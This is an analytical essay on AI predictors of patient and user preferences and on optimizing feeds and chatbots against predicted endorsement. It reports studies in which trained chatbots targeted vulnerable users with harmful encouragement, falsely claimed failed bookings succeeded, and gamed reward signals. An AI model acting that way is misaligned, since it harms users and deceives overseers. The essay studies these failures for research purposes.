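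Researchers therefore validate predictors the same way they test surrogates, by comparing predictions with the hypothetical choices of people who still have capacity. This shows whether a predictor can reproduce people's opinions about a condition most of them have never experienced, but not whether they would still hold those opinions once they were in it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict.

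A predictor of people's present answers may be less accurate about their later ones. Suppose it matches 70 percent of people's present answers to a yes-or-no question, 30 percent of people would later give the opposite answer, and these changes are unrelated to the predictor's mistakes. It would match the later answers of 58 percent of people, made up of the 49 percent it got right who did not change and the 9 percent it got wrong who did. A relative's prediction would lose accuracy in the same way. If the patient would have lost the capacity to decide by then, the later answer may not be the right target under substituted judgment.

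The hypothetical choices can also rest on mistakes. In *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, Meier and colleagues asked how likely a 70-year-old in Switzerland is to leave hospital alive after resuscitation that began outside hospital. Only 9.3 percent of respondents judged the chances correctly, and those who overestimated them were more likely to want resuscitation. A predictor with a perfect score on this survey would reproduce wishes that partly depend on a false belief. Researchers could easily address this by telling people the survival rate before asking what they want.

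A harder problem comes from what Earp and colleagues want to predict. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether their tool should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that fits the patient's values. They answer that it should predict the second. For example, they say that if someone used to refuse injections only because of a morbid fear of needles, doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs from that person now.

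Their proposed validation does not test this. A patient with a fear of needles might refuse the drugs in a hypothetical case. The validation would count a predictor as wrong if it rightly set that fear aside, just as it would if the predictor overrode a refusal the patient meant. To score the two differently, researchers would need an error model that identifies which refusals are mistakes. That seems harder when a refusal comes from dread of depending on others than when it comes from a fear of needles, because the dread could express either a passing fear or a lifelong value.

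Earp and colleagues suggest studying people close to losing capacity as well as using hypothetical cases. Researchers would make predictions from older data, compare them with what those people say shortly before they lose capacity, and ask again if they recover. These cases would be closer to the decisions that matter, though the research still could not include the patients who die.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

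Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized predictor would have no good use even if developers could build one. If the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, doctors and relatives should read those statements. If they don't, the model will still produce an answer, drawing on general patterns from its original training. Relatives could easily mistake that answer for the patient's own view, particularly if the model writes in the patient's style. No method can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to a particular message.

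Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever* instead. It would search the patient's records and show relevant statements word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose a treatment. She compares the two tools using the case of a woman who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived.

| What the woman's messages contain | Personalized predictor | Retriever |
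|---|---|---|
| A clear statement to a close friend a month earlier that she would hate such a life | Gives the right answer without the context | Shows the statement, its date and its context |
| Nothing relevant | Gives an answer anyway | Finds nothing, or unrelated remarks |
| Years of agreement with her church that ending life support is a sin, and recent private doubts | Repeats the more frequent view | Shows both |

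The last case is the strongest part of the argument, since most people leave mixed evidence. The woman kept repeating her church's teaching to her family because she feared their judgment, so most of her messages express the view she had begun to doubt. Giving more weight to private conversations would not help, because she expressed both views in private.

Whether the predictor is unhelpful without relevant statements depends on what people want from it. Marchegiani requires a prediction to be accurate and to rest on the patient's own values, which is what Earp and colleagues promised. Someone who cared only about accuracy could accept an answer based on general patterns, and in the Swiss test even the demographic model did better than partners. That person would have reason to prefer the personalized predictor only if it was more accurate than the survey-based one.

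Her claim that relevant statements make the predictor unnecessary is strongest when one of the statements is decisive. If a patient has left 15 remarks, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the right choice, and the remarks are independent, following the majority gives the right choice 79 percent of the time. A model could extract that answer more reliably than a distressed relative reading the list. In the church example, though, the remarks are not independent. They share a cause, the fear of judgment, so a hundred of them may be no better evidence than one.

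With the retriever, the people whose judgment the predictors were supposed to improve still have to weigh the evidence themselves. Marchegiani accepts this, and thinks a family should see where the evidence conflicts. A developer could combine the tools by retrieving the relevant messages, putting them in a language model's prompt and asking for a prediction alongside the sources. That would keep the dates and context that fine-tuning loses, but the prediction would still depend on assumptions about which remarks the patient meant.

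### The defence by Earp and colleagues

Earp and colleagues published their defence in April 2026, a month before Marchegiani's article, but it addresses many of the same issues. They respond to the worry that a fine-tuned model will fall back on its original training. Developers can control how strongly the personal data affects the model, they argue, but only experiments will show how well this works. They also point out that a model can offer reasons. It might cite an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Relatives could then judge how much the email matters, but they would have to find and check it to do so safely, which is the work Marchegiani wants the retriever to do.

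Earp and colleagues argue mainly by comparing the predictor with present practice. Relatives wrongly predict a patient's choice about a third of the time, many find the responsibility distressing, and some patients have no relatives. A predictor only as accurate as surrogates could still help those patients. Earp and colleagues intend it to advise surrogates and doctors, who would remain responsible.

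They are less convincing when they suggest that 85 percent accuracy, roughly the figure for digital twins built from interviews, would be far better than most surrogates achieve. The twins' figure is their accuracy divided by the rate at which people give the same answers when asked again. If that rate is 80 percent, the twin is right only 68 percent of the time, the same as surrogates. Even then, the two figures are not strictly comparable, because some survey questions offer more than two answers and are harder to guess. Marchegiani also treats the twins' score as plain accuracy, although she uses it to argue that a fine-tuned predictor would do worse.

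### Whether an accurate prediction is enough

Other critics would object to a predictor that was always right. Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding the patient's reasons, and that only another autonomous person can fully do this. A prediction could be correct by luck. They also doubt that surrogates would remain in charge, because few would feel able to overrule a tool with a better record than their own. (Both later helped to build the Swiss predictor.)

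Funer and Hempeler base their objection on the argument by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock that an advance directive is an act of will as well as evidence of what the patient would choose. A person makes a decision by signing a directive, but not by writing emails that suggest a preference. The bioethicist Marco Annoni makes a similar point against Earp and colleagues, and Marchegiani concedes that it may apply to much of what her retriever finds.

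Earp and colleagues accept that autonomy involves more than getting the preferred treatment, but hold that a decision based on a patient's values respects autonomy more than one that ignores them. This reply is convincing when nobody can ask the patient, but less so for an AI system whose users can answer. A designer can use predicted endorsement as evidence that a shift is good for a user, and the value of that evidence depends on how accurate the prediction is. But even an accurate prediction can't stand in for the user's permission, because the user has not given any.

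Most patients seem willing to accept prediction. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that asked 1,169 people whether they would want a predictor to be part of the decision if a car accident left them incapacitated. Of these, 78.9 percent were in favour and 15.2 percent were against. Supporters hoped to get the treatment they would have wanted or to spare their relatives some of the burden. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates also approved. Some of the others feared that hospitals would use predictors to limit expensive treatment.

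These answers support adding a predictor to a human decision, but not letting it decide. They also depend on the hope that the predictor would be accurate, and they do not show that people would hand over their private messages for it. In addition, 15.2 percent of respondents were opposed, and a hospital that used a predictor for everyone would override their wishes about how others should decide for them. A hospital could avoid that only by asking people while they are well.

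Some commentators would use the predictor at that earlier stage to draft an advance directive, which the person could correct and approve. The patient would then be making a real decision, which would answer much of the objection from autonomy. But the draft may influence what the person decides. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* describes a trial in Singapore in which people trained an AI agent to represent them in care planning, and the agent agreed with them 86.7 percent of the time. Choo, one of the researchers, warns against treating this figure as a measure of success, because people may have gone along with the agent. In about 12 percent of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant accepted its reasoning. One woman said it had given her "words to describe what I'm feeling". Choo sees a danger in that, since someone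 who adopts the agent's words may adopt its position too.

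## Optimizing a system against predicted endorsement

If designers train a feed or an assistant to maximize predicted endorsement, the training process tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. By contrast, a hospital predictor is used to answer one question about one patient, and nobody reworks the treatment thousands of times to get a better answer. Some of the behaviors kept in training score well because users would approve of them, and others because the predictor wrongly predicts approval. The score doesn't show which. An error that would hardly matter in a survey can therefore determine what the system learns to do.

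### Choosing the best of 100 policies

Suppose a designer has 100 candidate policies, each a complete way of running a feed. Each policy's true endorsement, meaning how much users would approve of the shifts it causes, is drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictor adds an independent error to each policy's true endorsement, drawn from the same distribution.

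If the designer only wants to know how the 100 policies would do on average, the errors mostly cancel, and the estimate will typically be off by about 0.1. But if the designer picks the policy with the highest prediction, the choice favors policies whose errors are large and positive. The predictions have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen policy's predicted endorsement averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. True endorsement and error contribute equally to the spread of the predictions, so the policy's true endorsement averages half of that, about 1.8, and error makes up the rest.

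Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both averages are 0 and both distributions are normal,

expected true value = predicted value × Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. A longer search makes the exaggeration worse.

| Number of candidates | Predicted endorsement of the winner | Its true endorsement | True endorsement of the best candidate |
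|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The designer has still done well, since a policy picked at random would be worth 0, and searching longer continues to help. Errors of this kind make the predictor overestimate the chosen policy's value, but they don't lead the designer to worse policies.

The winner among 100 policies has an average true endorsement of r × 2.51, where r is the correlation between predicted and true endorsement across policies. Here r is 0.71. If it were 0.2, the winner's true endorsement would average 0.5. Peng and colleagues found correlations near 0.2 for digital twins, but these are correlations across people, not policies, so they do not determine r. Errors about individual users partly cancel when a designer averages over many users, so a predictor that is poor at telling users apart may still rank feeds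 well. Shared errors, such as the twins' bias in favour of technology, do not cancel, and they distort the ranking whenever they raise the predictions for some feeds more than others.

A predictor's accuracy may also depend on how many bad options it has to reject. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated users, built to evaluate recommender systems, can identify the films their human counterparts had interacted with. The simulated users were right 82 percent of the time when half the films came from the person's own history, and 71 percent when one in ten did. Answering "no" to every film would have scored 90 percent in the second test. A feed that optimizes against a predictor searches a catalogue where unsuitable items may be far more common.

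### When more optimization makes things worse

To measure how true value changes during optimization, researchers need judgments of many outputs, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and used the gold model to evaluate the results.

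The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one the small model scored highest, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's. α sets the early gains, and β sets how fast they shrink. The score peaks at d = α / 2β. At twice that distance the system is no better than it was before optimization, and after that it is worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimization before the score fell.

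Independent, normally distributed noise can explain why the gold score grew more slowly than the small model's, but not why it fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

More data allows more optimization, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing among normally distributed options with noisy feedback, much like the choice among 100 policies. They prove that

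average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true values among responses, K is the divergence that the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. If K is large and p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. A thousand times as many answers buys an improvement of 38 percent.

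In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. Aouad and colleagues conclude that designers should increase K only logarithmically with the amount of data, because optimizing further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. This limit matters for predicting endorsement because users' real answers are scarce.

A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the "human" preferences in these experiments, so neither study measures how people's stated preferences differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues say this difference is another source of overoptimization, which their experiment leaves out.

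### Two tests on real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About 0.1 percent of replies get one. They trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then compared its predictions with live results for ten versions of the chatbot. The correlation was 0.95, high enough that they recommend the predictor for screening new versions before release. They then used the same predictor for training.

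Nobody had optimized those ten versions for hearts. Han and colleagues then trained new versions for predicted hearts alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested them live on at least a million prompts each. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of real hearts by 9.7 percent, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28 percent. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The chatbot also became more bubbly, and when the researchers optimized the objective too hard, the chatbot repeatedly ended with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

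The predictor worked, since users did send more hearts. But people often use a heart to end a warm conversation, so the chatbot could get hearts by ending conversations warmly. A perfectly accurate predictor of hearts would have rewarded this too. Similarly, a predictor can be right that users will say they approve of a shift when the system has learned only how to get them to say so. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to model. Approval of a shift that takes six months is a long-term signal.

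The other test used simulated users to train assistants and real users to judge them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had written to chatbots. In both cases, two other language models scored the finished conversations, and the assistant was trained on those scores. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn.

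| Measure | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing simulator | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-playing simulator, 0 to 100 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the fine-tuned simulator, 0 to 100 | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training against the role-playing simulator raised the score by 20 points, but real people could not tell the difference. The same models, with the same instructions, scored both assistants, so the problem was how the simulated user behaved. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write orderly messages, so an assistant gets little practice with people who are vague or withhold information. Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve the assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

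These results are a reason to build simulators from records of real behaviour. They also suggest an easy check: testing the assistant with a simulator it has not trained on. In the table, this test already shows much of the weakness that people later found. But a 58 percent preference is a modest gain, and the task was to help with a piece of writing over a few turns. Records of what people type to a chatbot contain little about how they would judge a change in themselves.

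### One model for the forecast and the verdict

Using one language model to predict both a shift and the user's verdict on it is convenient, but the two predictions can then contain the same errors.

Suppose a drift forecast and an endorsement predictor each fail to flag 20 percent of the harmful shifts. If their failures are independent, both miss the same harmful shift 4 percent of the time. In general, when each misses a share q and the correlation between their misses is c, both miss together with probability

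q² + c × q × (1 − q)

The figure is 12 percent with a correlation of 0.5 and 20 percent with a correlation of 1, at which point the second check adds nothing. A designer who sees the two checks agree may still take that as confirmation.

The errors are likely to agree when they have the same cause. A model trained on logs from a feed full of angry political videos may learn to predict that people's interest in such videos grows by itself. The drift forecast then classifies the growth as natural, and the predictor classifies it as something users chose and predicts that they will approve. Separate prompts for the two tasks don't remove the shared cause. A model from another company may help, but only to the extent that its errors differ, and companies train their models on much of the same text.

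Using one model for both tasks did no obvious damage in *RLHS*, but the researchers supplied the facts about each product, and no such list of facts exists for a person's future tastes. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses simulators designed to play the user and also assess each reply from the user's point of view. This gives the assistant more frequent feedback, but a simulator that misunderstands users will write the wrong messages and approve of the wrong replies. A Gemini model with a checklist graded the trained assistants, so the grades do not show whether people would prefer those assistants.

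### Moving users to where the predictor fails

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, optimization produced answers that the reward model could not score accurately. A system that influences people can also change them so that a predictor cannot accurately predict what they would endorse.

Suppose a predictor correctly estimates that 70 percent of a feed's ordinary users approve of what the feed has done to their tastes. Among people who watch for more than four hours a day, 40 percent approve, but the predictor estimates 90 percent because it was trained on surveys that included almost no such people. They make up 1 percent of users at first, and 30 percent after the designer optimizes the feed for predicted approval.

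| | Predicted approval | True approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| After optimization | 76% | 61% |

A check before optimization would have found the predictor almost perfect. The predictor has not changed since, but the feed has moved people into the group whose approval it overestimates. Predicted approval has therefore risen while true approval has fallen. The independent errors in the choice among 100 policies could not cause this. Carroll and colleagues' learned user model erred in the same direction, overrating the unpenalized feed.

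Something similar can happen without any change in people's tastes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users learn what a chatbot is good at and change what they ask. A chatbot can therefore raise its average score by getting users to send the prompts it handles well, even if it doesn't answer any prompt better.

If a system can tell which users the predictor misjudges, it can exploit those errors without changing anyone's mind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as wanting to take drugs again. Some rewarded it for encouraging them, and it learned to do so. When only 2 percent of users were like this, it learned to recognize them from cues in their background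 and encouraged them while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

Optimizing for the average rating doesn't prevent this. A chatbot that encouraged everybody would lose the good ratings of the other 98 percent, but one that can tell users apart can get better ratings from the 2 percent while keeping the others. The chatbot that targeted the 2 percent scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the data, with little effect on the behaviour. They also had another model discard harmful conversations before training. In a booking task, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

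All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them easy to exploit. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. A user whose objection a predictor misses is the equivalent of an exploitable user, because the predictor will predict that this person endorses whatever the feed does.

### Retraining on users the system has changed

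When a predictor becomes outdated, developers usually collect fresh answers and retrain it. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds and training a new reward model before each should raise the final gold score by β × d × ln k. The gain comes from keeping the reward model trained on the system's current outputs. Retraining does not remove the part of the shortfall caused by ordinary noise.

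The calculation assumes that the source of the fresh answers stays the same, as the gold model did, but real users change. Suppose 20 percent of people would approve of becoming more interested in outrage before a feed has influenced them, and 90 percent approve afterward. Approval in a survey would be 20 percent before the feed has influenced anyone, 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41 percent once it has influenced 30 percent of users, and 62 percent once it has influenced 60 percent. At that point, a designer who requires majority approval would let the feed influence everybody.

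The mix of preference states in the data has changed, so the influenced users' judgment gradually becomes the standard for the rest, without the designer deciding that it should. This happens even though neither group has changed its view, every answer in the survey is sincere, and the retrained predictor may reproduce those answers perfectly.

The effect grows when users who object leave. If 60 of 100 users object to what a feed has done and half of those quit, approval rises from 40 percent to 57 percent (40 of the remaining 70). The data can also stop covering whole subjects. *When Both Sides Adapt* notes that users who learn that a model is bad at a task stop asking for it, so a test with those users may miss an improvement in the next version. Similarly, a feed that once recommended classical music badly may get no further evidence on whether its users would welcome developing a taste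 for it.

### Identical personas that become different people

A designer could avoid influenced survey data by comparing simulated users. The designer gives a language model the same persona twice, shows one copy feed A and the other feed B, and asks each for a verdict. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, found that the two copies can end up simulating different people, so the comparison may not be a clean experiment.

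Their explanation is that a persona specifies very little, so a model playing "a 30-year-old man" must fill in the rest using everything in the conversation. If a health coach talks to him in technical terms, the model may infer that he is a serious athlete. If the coach keeps to generalities, it may infer that he rarely exercises. Such inferences are often reasonable in the text language models learn from, because athletes seek out technical coaches, but not in a real randomized trial, where chance decides which coach a man gets.

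Lin and colleagues tested six language models in three settings, using personas that gave only the age and sex of real people. In one setting, the simulated users read a statement on immigration that stressed either border security or what immigrants contribute, then said how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In the other two, an assistant discussed a book or a film with them, favourably or unfavourably, and they said how likely they were to read or watch it. For most models, Lin and colleagues ran 30 trials with each of 100 personas, and every trial included both versions. For Gemini 3 Flash, they ran 5 trials with each of 10 personas.

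To detect drift, Lin and colleagues also asked about things the intervention should not affect, such as race, citizenship and political party. They compared the two groups' answers using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the share giving each answer. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, though chance alone keeps it a little above 0. They found substantial distances across models and settings, although the two smallest models showed very little in the film setting. They suspect that more capable models may drift more because such models are better at inferring a person from context.

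This drift distorts the comparison an endorsement test makes. Suppose men of 30 are either keen on politics or indifferent to it. Keen men approve of their feed 80 percent of the time and indifferent men 30 percent, whether the feed is political or plain, so neither feed is better. But the model simulates a keen man in 70 percent of runs after a political feed and in 30 percent after a plain one. The test would therefore show 65 percent approval for the political feed and 45 percent for the plain one.

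- Approval of the political feed: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65 percent
- Approval of the plain feed: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45 percent

The political feed appears to be 20 points better only because the model simulated different men for each feed. More runs would only make the designer more confident in the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues describe the observed difference as the true effect plus a selection bias, which can inflate the effect or hide it. A system trained against such simulated users could raise its score by talking in ways that lead the model to simulate someone who is easy to please.

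Lin and colleagues reduced the drift by having the model fill in further details, such as religion or views related to the question, and fixing the same details for both copies. Over repeated rounds, the estimated effects changed and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the first estimates. Details tied to the question usually reduced the drift, but adding general facts such as income and education sometimes made it worse. For GPT-OSS-20B, the added details made little difference in the book and film settings. Detailed data on a real person should leave a model less to invent, but the researchers tested short personas, not digital twins.

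Their check is also harder to use on preference shifts. One statement about immigration should not change which party someone supports, so a difference in party shows that the model has drifted into simulating a different person. But six months of political videos might change someone's party. A designer who finds more Republicans among the simulated users after feed A cannot tell whether the model simulated an effect of the feed or switched to different people. Race and citizenship are safer to check, but Lin and colleagues found that such facts can stay the same while the simulated person changes in other ways that affect the verdict.

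### Compared with a drift penalty

We can use an invented example to check whether predicted endorsement does better than the drift penalty it was meant to replace. In the example, a feed shifts two of a user's preferences. Her interest in outrage rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which she would reject if asked. Her taste for classical music rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and she is glad it did. Without the feed, her interest in outrage would have reached 0.25 and her taste for classical music would have stayed at 0.1.

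The designer has one user model, trained on logs from a feed that was already pushing outrage. The model forecasts that the user's interest in outrage would have reached 0.55 by itself, and it predicts that she endorses the result. For music, both the forecast and the predicted endorsement are correct. The drift penalty blocks any shift that ends more than 0.1 from the forecast.

| | Outrage | Classical music |
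|---|---|---|
| Actual shift | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Forecast without the feed | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| True value without the feed | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Distance from the forecast | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Drift penalty | Passes it | Blocks it |
| Predicted endorsement | Passes it | Passes it |
| The user's own verdict | Rejects it | Welcomes it |

The predictor allows the shift toward classical music, which the penalty blocks even though its forecast is perfect. Both safeguards fail on outrage because they rely on the same misleading logs, so using them together would not have caught that shift either. If outrage also keeps the user watching longer than string quartets do, a feed trained for engagement among the approved shifts will concentrate on outrage.

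Replacing the penalty with the predictor can also remove a useful safeguard. Suppose the designer corrects the drift forecast to 0.25, perhaps with data from people who never used the feed, but the predictor stays wrong. The outrage shift now ends 0.35 from the forecast, so the penalty blocks it, but a designer who had dropped the penalty would still let it through. Using both safeguards doesn't solve the problem, because with the corrected forecast the penalty blocks both the music shift and the outrage shift, while the predictor passes both. If a shift has to satisfy both safeguards, the user loses the music she welcomes, and if either is enough, she gets the outrage she rejects. The safeguards' outputs no longer distinguish the two shifts, so the designer would have to ask her which one she welcomes.

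## Correcting predictions with a sample of real answers

Designers predict users' answers because they cannot ask everyone, but they can usually ask a few people. An *audit sample* is a random set of cases in which the designer asks the real users and compares their answers with the predictions. Two hundred answers show how far the predictions are off on average, though they don't identify which of 10,000 users object to what a feed has done to them.

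### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for scientists who have many cheap machine predictions and few real measurements. To estimate an average, it takes the mean prediction over all N cases and corrects it with the n audited ones:

estimate = mean of all N predictions + mean of (real answer − prediction) over the n audited cases

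Survey statisticians call this correction the difference estimator when it is applied to averages. It works even if the predictor is poor, but the audited and unaudited cases must come from the same population, and the predictor must not have learned from the audit answers. A predictor trained on those answers would fit them unusually well, making the correction too small.

The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically misses because the designer asked only a sample, is

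√( Var(real − predicted) / n + Var(predicted) / N )

Suppose a predictor predicts that 80 percent of 10,000 users endorse a shift. The designer asks a random sample of 200 users whether they endorse it. The predictor had classified 160 of them as endorsers and 40 as objectors. The table shows two possible results.

| | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted endorsers who object | 40 of 160 | 16 of 160 |
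| Predicted objectors who endorse | 10 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Correction | −15 points | −6 points |
| Corrected estimate | 65% | 74% |
| Standard error | 3.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Standard error of the 200 answers alone | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |

The weak predictor is right about three quarters of the users, but it adds nothing to the estimate. Of the 200 people asked, 130 endorsed the shift, so their answers alone also give 65 percent, with the same standard error. The strong predictor is right about nine users in ten, and without it the designer would have needed nearly 400 answers for the same precision.

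An extension called PPI++ makes the estimate slightly more precise when the predictor is weak. It multiplies every prediction by a weight λ between 0 and 1, both in the overall mean and in the correction, and chooses the λ that minimizes the standard error. For the weak predictor, the best λ is about 0.5, which lowers the standard error to 3.1 points and makes the estimate from 200 answers about as precise as one from 240 answers without predictions.

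When predictions are plentiful and λ is at its best value, n real answers combined with predictions are worth n / (1 − r²) real answers alone, where r is the correlation between predicted and real answers across people. The correlations found for digital twins are low. At 0.2, roughly what Peng and colleagues measured, 200 real answers are worth 208. At Kinzinger and Hartmann's 0.59, they are worth about 307. The correlation has to reach 0.71 for predictions to double the value of the real answers.

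### Small savings with language models

Tests with language models as survey respondents have mostly found small gains. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used 100 human answers to correct simulated answers to three survey questions, on what Americans eat, how their standard of living compares with their parents', and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Without correction, the four ways they tried of prompting or fine-tuning the models gave estimates that were off by an average of 35 to 86 percent, depending on the method.

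Correction with full weight on the predictions cut the average error to between 7 and 19 percent, but made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone, as if the researchers had asked only 57 to 68 people. With a tuned weight, the average error fell to about 3 to 5 percent, and the estimates were slightly more precise than the human answers alone. In the best case, the diet question with profiles built from people's earlier answers, 100 human answers gave the precision of 114. Krsteski and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a fixed number of human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its output, and recommend using most of them for correction.

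Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found much the same with digital twins. Tuned correction lowered the average squared error by 3.6 percent on the Twin-2K-500 data and by 1.5 percent on a large survey about the 2024 American election. The best weight was zero for 26 of the 68 twin questions and 40 of the 133 election questions, which means the designer might as well discard the predictions for those questions.

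Plausible digital twins replace few human answers because they can match a population without predicting how its members differ. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling the simulated answers at random among the people would leave the average unchanged, though the shuffled answers would contain no information about any individual. In 12 behavioural studies that they reconstructed, twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average. They then tried a more favourable subject, how partisans think the other party sees them, where a person's own party bears directly on the answer. Newer models and richer personal data improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people the researchers had to ask. Audit answers can correct a predictor's average, but as Wang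 and colleagues note, they cannot add information about individuals that the predictions lack.

Some researchers skip the correction: they check a model against human data once, then treat its later answers as human. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that such a check cannot rule out systematic bias in the next study. They cite a comparison with 156 published studies, in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. Depending on the model, the comparison also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A designer who used such a model to compare two feeds could easily find a difference in endorsement that real users do not show.

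*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators* takes a middle position.

This 2026 paper proposes a rule that researchers use a model's estimates only after they have come close enough to human answers in a validation test. The rule covers averages and explicitly does not validate simulations of individuals.

### Choosing whom to ask

A designer with a fixed number of questions can also choose how to divide them among the items of a survey. Ye and Yoganarasimhan work out the best split. If all items matter equally and cost the same, the number of people asked about each item should be proportional to the square root of the variance in its answers that the predictions don't explain.

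Suppose a feed has moved users toward classical music and toward politics, and A is 0.04 for their verdicts on the music and 0.16 for those on the politics. With 300 answers to collect, the designer should ask 100 people about music and 200 about politics, which makes the total squared error 10 percent lower than asking 150 about each. The designer doesn't know A before asking, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model on past surveys to predict it from a question's wording. 

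Using these predictions together with tuned correction lowered the average squared error by 11.4 percent for the twins and 10.5 percent for the election survey, mostly because of the better split. If the predicted A is wrong, the designer wastes some questions, but the estimates stay valid.

For individual users, the natural rule is to ask when the prediction is uncertain or the stakes are high. Suppose that allowing a shift the user would reject does 10 units of harm, blocking one she would welcome does 1, and interrupting her with a question does 0.5. If p is the predicted chance that she objects, allowing the shift does 10p units of harm on average and blocking it does 1 − p. Asking does the least harm when p is between 5 and 50 percent. For a more serious shift, where a wrong approval does 100 units of harm, the designer should start asking at 0.5 percent.

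A weak predictor saves few questions under this rule. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 40 percent of the users the predictor flagged would object, and 8.4 percent of the rest would too. Both figures fall between 5 and 50 percent, so the designer would have to ask everybody.

The rule also fails if the predictor is confident and wrong, because a low p never triggers a question. The designer therefore has to keep asking some users at random, including those the predictor seems sure about, and then weight the answers before averaging them. If the designer asks every user the predictor is unsure about but only one in 20 of the others, each answer from the others should count 20 times.

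### Predictions that can only veto

A designer can also restrict how a prediction is used. Under a veto-only rule, a predicted objection blocks a shift, but predicted approval never permits one. Permission must come from something else, such as the user's own answer or a drift penalty that the shift has already passed.

This limits the damage from the predictor's errors. A false objection prevents a change the user would have welcomed, while a missed objection leaves her no worse off than she would be without the predictor. Among the 1,000 users, the veto would protect 20 objectors, deprive 30 people of a shift they would have liked, and do nothing for the other 80 objectors. The veto is worthwhile if an unwelcome shift does more than one and a half times as much harm as a welcome one does good.

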